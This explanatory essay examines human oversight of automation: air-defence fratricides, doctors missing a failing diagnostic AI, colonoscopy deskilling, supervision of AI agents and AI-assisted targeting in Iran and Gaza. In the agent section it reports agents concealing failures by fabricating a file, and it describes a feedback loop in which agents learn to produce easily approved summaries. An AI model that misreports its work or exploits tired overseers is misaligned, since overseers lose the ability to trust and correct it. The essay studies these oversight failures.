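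The machines differ as well. Aegis has automatic functions for querying aircraft, identifying them and firing, which a crew can turn on individually. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Patriot's crews were also watching for ballistic missiles, which leave so little time to respond that some automation is unavoidable. So the comparison can't separate the effect of staffing from the effects of equipment and mission.

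Hawley puts more weight on expertise. After the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less. After 2003 it added false identifications to the training and taught crews to question the system. But as of 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake. Hawley has come to doubt that any training is enough, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

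*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, lists three things an operator needs for real control: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's decisions. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of the second and third, and the director who readied the launchers lacked the first. Bode and Watts support new international law on autonomous weapons, so they have a position to defend, but their list fits these cases well.

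### Did software development set operators up to fail?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects that most accounts of these accidents start too late. They cover the last few minutes or the crew's training, but the important mistakes may have happened years earlier in an office.

Ding blames the waterfall model, in which the military writes detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators test it near the end, when changes are expensive. He argues that this process produces confusing displays and leaves some hazards undiscovered and others unrepaired even after testers have found them.

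He has good evidence for all three. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor included it in training. In 1991, a Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error made its tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The crew had little chance of knowing how unreliable their machine had become.

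The 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, is closer to a mode error. The captain had switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Ding reports that the captain had come to prefer this mode partly because some automated functions were hard to understand. When the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

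The objection is less convincing when Ding plays down what crews and commanders could have done. He thinks more experienced operators would probably not have made the Patriot much safer, because its IFF failures left them too little time and information. But the Ministry of Defence found that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado. The instruction to engage early came from the Army's doctrine and training, not the software. The missing radio equipment and IFF codes were deployment failures.

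Ding's cases also don't show that the waterfall model causes accidents, which would require comparing accident rates under different development methods. The three accidents he examines in detail all involved software built in this traditional way, but Patriot and Aegis were also used successfully for decades with software built the same way. His only contrasting case is the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. That is encouraging, but scheduling flights is very different from identifying missiles, and Ding notes that the case covers a single mission.

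Both kinds of cause contributed to the F/A-18 shoot-down. The people who wrote Patriot's requirements could not have been expected to foresee a standby procedure that commanders adopted during a war. But the commanders had to improvise because the automatic mode offered no better way to get a second look. A warning that any launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have prevented the accident, and so might a director who knew the system better.

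The Army had been warned before the shoot-downs. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, but he did not persuade them. After the shoot-downs, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army could have acted on much of it without waiting for new software, by changing how it trained crews and when it used automatic mode.

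## Do experts notice when a machine starts to fail, and do they keep the skill to take over?

The Patriot crews had about a minute to work out that their machine was wrong, but a doctor who uses a diagnostic program every day has many more chances to notice that it has begun to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice.

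### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in tests, but had edited its recommendations to become less accurate over the session. The AI was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

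Participants working with the AI classified 81 per cent of the sounds correctly in the first of four blocks and 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, when it scored 90 per cent. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it.

The unaided scores come from half of the participants, who answered before seeing each recommendation and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness and harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

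The AI was always wrong in that block, so the 58 per cent is also the catch rate. That is far higher than the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, but it is poor for a choice between two answers, where guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the other answer each time.

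Few participants even noticed that the AI had got worse. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned a decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Participants also lost confidence in themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last, and their confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Among those who answered first, confidence in the unaided answer had clearly fallen by the third block, although those answers were as good as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

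Simple arithmetic shows why that mistake would be reasonable. Suppose a physician is right about 80 per cent of heart sounds unaided, believes that the AI is right about 96 per cent, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The physician would then expect to disagree with the AI on about 22 sounds in 100, and would expect the AI to be right in 19 of those 22. In any single disagreement, the physician would do well to defer to the AI.

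The only sign that the AI is failing is how often the physician disagrees with it. This physician should normally expect to disagree on about two in ten sounds. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, that rises to four or five, which could pass for a run of difficult cases. If it drops to zero, it rises to eight. The out-of-date cut-offs in the London breast-screening trial also showed up only in a count. A person listening for murmurs probably won't keep such a count, though a computer easily can.

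### Why answering first did not help

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, a way to make people think through a case for themselves. It should protect against anchoring, and in this experiment it should also have made their disagreements with the machine obvious.

Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and in the last block those who answered first scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap in a single block could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the benefit that the researchers had predicted. The participants who answered first formed their own view but abandoned it too often, perhaps because they had little confidence in it. Asking people to answer first may therefore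 do little for those who don't trust their own judgment.

The experiment was small and artificial. Nearly half the participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. They knew only the patient's sex, the patient's age group and where on the chest the recording came from, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. The decline was also unusually fast and complete, and it always came in the same order. Because the mismatched traces appeared only in the last block, nobody can separate their effect from the effect of the wrong recommendations. Seven of the AI's ten errors in the first three blocks were false alarms, which a cautious doctor may be more willing to accept than a missed murmur.

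The participants had one task, no waiting patients and an AI that ended up wrong every time, which should have made the failure easier to notice. A program whose accuracy slipped from 96 to 88 per cent over a year would give a busy doctor much less evidence that it was failing.

### Steady machines and changeable ones

An older experiment gave more hopeful results. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

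After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability switched. The switching seems to have kept the second group alert. When people had nothing to do but monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

On that evidence, the participants in the heart-sound experiment should have done well, since they had a single task and an AI whose reliability changed. They did not, and one likely reason is that the two tasks are hard in different ways. Someone who looked at the simulator's displays could probably see a malfunction, so detecting it depended on looking. The people listening to heart sounds were already paying attention but had difficulty deciding whether to believe themselves or the AI. The pattern of change may also matter, because reliability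 that keeps going up and down repeatedly reminds people that it can change, while a single decline gives them no reminder until it is under way.

### Out of the loop

Even someone who notices a failure at once may struggle to take over. People who do a job by hand keep track of the situation as part of the work, but people who watch a machine do it have to make a separate effort to keep track. If they haven't, they must work out what is happening just when they need to act. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

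Automation creates a trade-off. Across 18 experiments that compared machines doing more or less of the same job, people generally performed better on routine work when the machine did more. Nine of the experiments also measured how people coped when the machine failed and they had to take over. In five of these, people coped worse if the machine had been doing more. Situation awareness showed a similar but less consistent pattern, falling with more automation in five of 11 experiments and rising in two.

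The trade-off looked steepest when the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. People who are handed a choice can skip the thinking about the situation that they would need to do to make it themselves. A machine that recommends an action for approval has already made the choice, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself avoid the problem. But the estimate of how steeply people's ability to take over declines at this point rests on only two experiments.

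Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and real control rooms are more complicated. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of such systems essentially unpredictable. The launcher standby that led to the F/A-18 shoot-down supports their point, since few experimenters would have thought to include it. The experiments are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it will be in a particular workplace.

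### The ironies of automation

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A pilot who has not flown by hand for five years may take over badly, and needs practice. A pilot who has lost track of the last five minutes of a flight may also take over badly, but a clear display could quickly help.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues summarise its central irony as that an operator's skills and awareness decline as the automated system becomes more capable, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most.

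Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a year, ten of them emergencies, and a machine takes over the 990 ordinary ones. The operator must still handle the ten emergencies, but without the practice that the other 990 cases provided. Improving the machine can make this worse. If it learns to handle eight of the emergencies, the operator will see only two a year, and these will probably be the hardest.

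Bainbridge also recognised that the problem can take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise a new machine often used to do the work by hand. The hotline workers in Allegheny County and most of the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had that experience, so their successors may not do as well.

People in aviation have worried for decades that pilots who rely on automation will miss its failures or lose the skill to take over. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recall that a senior pilot called younger colleagues who lacked the skill and confidence to fly without automation "children of the magenta line", after the colour of the computer-generated route on their displays. They cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco as a sign that the problem persists. The pilots relied on the autothrottle to control speed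 without realising that they had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

However, the crash is weak evidence that the pilots had lost skill. They did not know they needed to take over, so a loss of situation awareness explains the crash at least as well. To detect deskilling, researchers need to measure how well people work unaided before and after they start using a machine.

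### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning in general and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

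In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. It turned on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

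The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired.

This objection is weaker than it looks because the doctors may not have been much busier overall. The count covers only diagnostic examinations, which increased mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, freeing doctors to see patients from the waiting list. But the suspension creates another problem, because these patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

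In the three months after the system arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors' own searching declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something else, such as a change in the patients, lowered detection in all the examinations. The study does not show which explanation is right.

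The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 male doctors. The men's drop could be chance. This is weak evidence that women are more easily deskilled, because the women started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the larger drops at the centres that started with high rates.

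It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few for a useful comparison.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani doubts that a doctor with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked on a screen may search less actively when no marks appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

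Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or misleading. The idea is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In its reply to these and other critics, the Polish team described its study as "hypothesis-generating".

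A study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the figures in the table are best compared within each row.

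| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, because three with low detection rates performed few examinations in the last phase.

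The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill. That would be reassuring for a hospital that abandons its software, but less so for one where the software fails one morning, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

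The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The statistical uncertainty is also wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate, close to the Polish figure.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, finds more reassurance in a three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital. Doctors with high detection rates at the start got better even at examinations without AI, while those with low rates neither improved nor declined. The editorial acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system.

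*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, draws a more worrying conclusion. Examinations without AI found large adenomas more often than those with AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study did not assign patients to AI at random, so those examined without it may have had more cancer to begin with. The letter still raises a good question about all of these studies, because doctors could keep the same detection rate while finding more harmless growths and fewer dangerous ones.

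### People who never learn the skill

Ong and colleagues worry more about "never skilling", in which people who train with AI never acquire the skill. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this, because there is no earlier skill to measure.

The evidence from colonoscopy is sparse but somewhat encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it. But the study used past records from only six doctors, so ordinary differences between them could explain the result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on but kept no clear benefit afterwards. They gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last. If that practice would normally have improved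 their detection rate, an unchanged rate could mean they learned less than they normally would.

None of the colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors found growths that the AI had missed, which is the skill an overseer needs. Doctors who find fewer growths when working alone will probably also find fewer of the ones the AI misses, but this is an inference. In the heart-sound experiment, participants judged the sounds as well unaided at the end as at the beginning, yet they still accepted many wrong recommendations. Keeping people's skills in practice may therefore be necessary for good oversight but not sufficient.

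### Does supervising AI agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and that long use of automation, including overseeing an agent, weakens all three.

The claim combines processes that work at different speeds. Attention can fade within an hour, while a skill may take months or years to decay. People who have been watching passively may also be confused for the first minutes after taking over. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but far too quickly for the cause to be a loss of programming skill. Rest might restore an overseer's attention, but it would not restore a lost skill.

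The evidence that supervising agents does lasting harm is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who find the work stultifying and feel distant from the code they must review. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but a skilled person who is short of time might take them too. Another study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But brain activity during a task does not show what someone can do later without help, and writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's work.

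The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar argument about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It raises the question of when the lawyer will lose the instinct for strategic omissions. The article claims that in many cases today, overseers could no longer do the job without the AI, but it gives no measurements of lawyers or other overseers to support this. The worry is reasonable, but we can only guess how quickly such a loss would happen or whether regular reviewing would prevent it.

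Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would make agents harder to oversee, even if no developer intended it. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on them. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, and training counts that approval as a success, the next version will produce more such summaries, which make careless approval even easier.

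Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this loop with research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily, and that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find. But they call the whole loop "potential" and report no case in which an agent's output changed because its overseers had become less careful. To look for one, they propose checking whether an agent's style shifts as its users show signs of fatigue.

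They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a plan is already under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it does not show that overseeing them causes lasting harm. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. That may be true, but rapid change also makes it risky to predict how today's overseers will fare with later systems.

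Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers often align agents by training them on people's preferences, and that people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. If overseers become less careful, the training signal will become less reliable too.

Researchers could distinguish deskilling from fatigue directly by giving programmers code with known errors when they start supervising agents and again a year later, and comparing them with colleagues who spent the year writing code themselves. If both groups caught fewer errors after a long day but only the supervisors got worse over the year, that would be good evidence of deskilling. If the supervisors did as well after a night's sleep as they had a year earlier, the problem would be fatigue.

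## Can human approval control military targeting at machine speed?

Even a rested and well-practised overseer needs time to check a recommendation. In war, where a wrong approval can kill, software can now propose targets faster than people can check them.

### From sensor to strike order

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to help choose what to attack. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone footage automatically. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a system that now covers almost the whole process:

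1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. For each target, it suggests which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction.
4. An officer is supposed to review the target before anyone issues a strike order.
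5. After the strike, the system reads the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

The officer at step 4 is a human in the loop. According to Newswav, the admiral in charge of the campaign promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI cuts work that once took hours or days to seconds.

However, the software selects and combines the evidence for a target before the officer sees it. The officer may not know how old that evidence is, or whether the software works well in that part of the world. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Its stated confidence could be just as high there, and the screen might not show the officer that it was less accurate.

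### How much time does a reviewer have?

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A day has 1,440 minutes, so one person who reviewed 1,000 targets without a break would have 1.44 minutes for each, or about 86 seconds. Every further reviewer working in parallel adds another 1.44 minutes per target. With *n* reviewers and *N* targets a day:

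minutes per target = 1,440 × *n* / *N*

If reviewers work 12-hour shifts, the figure halves.

The number of reviewers is not public. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, has claimed that Maven cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. If each person worked a 12-hour shift, 20 people would have a combined 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours. The comparison is rough because these officers did more than give final approval, but it suggests how much human checking can be lost when software does the analysis.

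The first day's figure may also mislead because it measures the pace of strikes, not reviews. Planners could have examined many fixed sites weeks or years earlier, which would have given them more time, but their information could then have gone out of date. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That allows 4.2 minutes per target for each reviewer working around the clock.

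Whether this is enough depends on what there is to check. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour, enough time to look at a recent image, search for the building's name and read any warnings about the data. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 500 hours of work, or 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A military that can strike that many targets in a day could surely find 42 reviewers, so the shortage of time is partly a staffing choice.

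The tempo is also partly a choice. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. There is no such deadline for striking a building. There is a better case for hurrying when the target is a truck carrying a missile launcher, because it may drive away, but that doesn't justify hurrying through everything else on the target list.

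Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review. He also warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. More reviewers would help with the short window, but they would help less with a design flaw, because it might affect what all of them see.

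### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are as high as 175.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Air Force Times, it had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. A reviewer could have found this out quickly, but only by looking beyond the targeting data.

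The first official accounts blamed people. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. Klare writes that intelligence maps had not recorded the site's conversion to civilian use, and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials said at the time that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

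The maps may have been old partly because nobody had made them a priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

Later accounts give more detail about what went wrong:

- Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
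- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because military computer systems did not communicate with one another. The Decoder takes this from a Los Angeles Times report.
- Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

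These accounts can all be true, but they point to different failures of oversight. If the analyst's note never arrived, the reviewers lacked evidence that someone else had. If the platform showed them a warning that a record was old, they went ahead despite having information about the machine's state that overseers often lack, and a clearer display would not have helped much.

Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. That may be right in the narrow sense that the software handled an old record as designed. Officials who blame human error and investigators who blame reliance on AI may be describing the same act. If an officer approved the school because it was on the list, without checking the record behind it, that was a human error caused by automation bias.

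Anthropic's language model Claude, another part of the system, worked alongside Maven to identify points of interest, although The New York Times reported that it did not create targets directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he too did not know what role his company's product had played in the strike, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

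All of this rests on leaks and unnamed officials, some of whom have an interest in protecting either the software or the people who used it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In early July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. Around then, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November.

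The US military has made this kind of mistake before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab to an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in Afghanistan in 2021, which killed ten civilians. The 2015 strike happened two years before Project Maven began. Removing the software would therefore not remove the danger, though software can make such a mistake lead to a strike more quickly.

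### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The fullest account of officers approving AI-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

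The officers said that after an internal check of a sample found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, the army allowed them to adopt the system's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

If Lavender was wrong about one in ten of the 37,000 people it marked, it misidentified 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex can catch an error only if the person is a woman. Longer reviews of the same kind would not have caught the men whom the software mistook for fighters, because nothing the reviewer checked could distinguish a civilian man from a militant.

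The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two sides disagree outright about what Lavender was. They disagree less directly about the reviews, because the military described what its rules require while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers under pressure treated a required examination as a formality. The officers' account is hard to verify because they are anonymous. Not everyone on the list became the target of a strike. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not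 published any.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Officers who understand AI might review its suggestions better. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a version of this idea in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI, and participants could change their answers. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

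People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too heavily. Over-reliance levelled off among people with the most experience. How readily people switched their answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If the same holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could move them from trusting it too little to trusting it too much, though this is a guess. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who choose to learn about it may differ from others in ways that also affect their trust. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no crew and nobody's life at risk. Military training could prepare soldiers to judge AI better than casual familiarity does, or the pressure of combat could make their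 judgment worse.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not require a human in the loop before a weapon fires, although many people assume it does. The appropriate level of judgement can depend on the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise it when deciding to deploy a weapon, well before the weapon selects a target.

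The directive does require developers to test weapons under realistic circumstances. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, which directly addresses the problem of automation state. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

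In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) defends this approach because it covers the full range of systems and leaves people responsible for what they deploy. But the word "appropriate" sets no standard that a reviewer can measure. The directive also concerns weapons, and a program that proposes targets is not a weapon. The senior review would therefore probably not apply to a system like Maven, even though its list of targets may decide who is attacked.

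### What Washington and Beijing said

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on CNBC the next day, giving at least two versions of what the leaders had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both.

One version of the requirement is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first could cover every target on a list, while the second could allow a president to order a war and leave the targets to software. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a person in the loop, a person on the loop or the person who wrote the plan.

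China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement Bessent described in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two rivals' public endorsement of the principle has some value, but Maven already met both versions of it on paper when it helped select targets in Iran.

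### Should the law require a human decision?

Some people would require human approval even if it made targeting less accurate. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that a person should decide afresh each time whether to use force, even if a machine might be more accurate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with more than 200 member organisations, wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control". On this view, evidence that reviewers add errors does not refute the requirement. But a signature is not enough to meet it, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly decided afresh whether to kill him.

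Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react immediately. The group argues that the speed and volume that make autonomous weapons useful also weaken human oversight. It thinks requirements will be much harder to add once the military depends on these systems.

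A five-second review is so short that one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent four times as long on each target. The group presents its proposal as a minimum. If nobody acted, the weapon would wait for a person, whereas now it might fire. This would be a real improvement for weapons that would otherwise act alone. It would not change anything for a target list that officers already approve, and the exceptions exclude many of the cases in which time is shortest.

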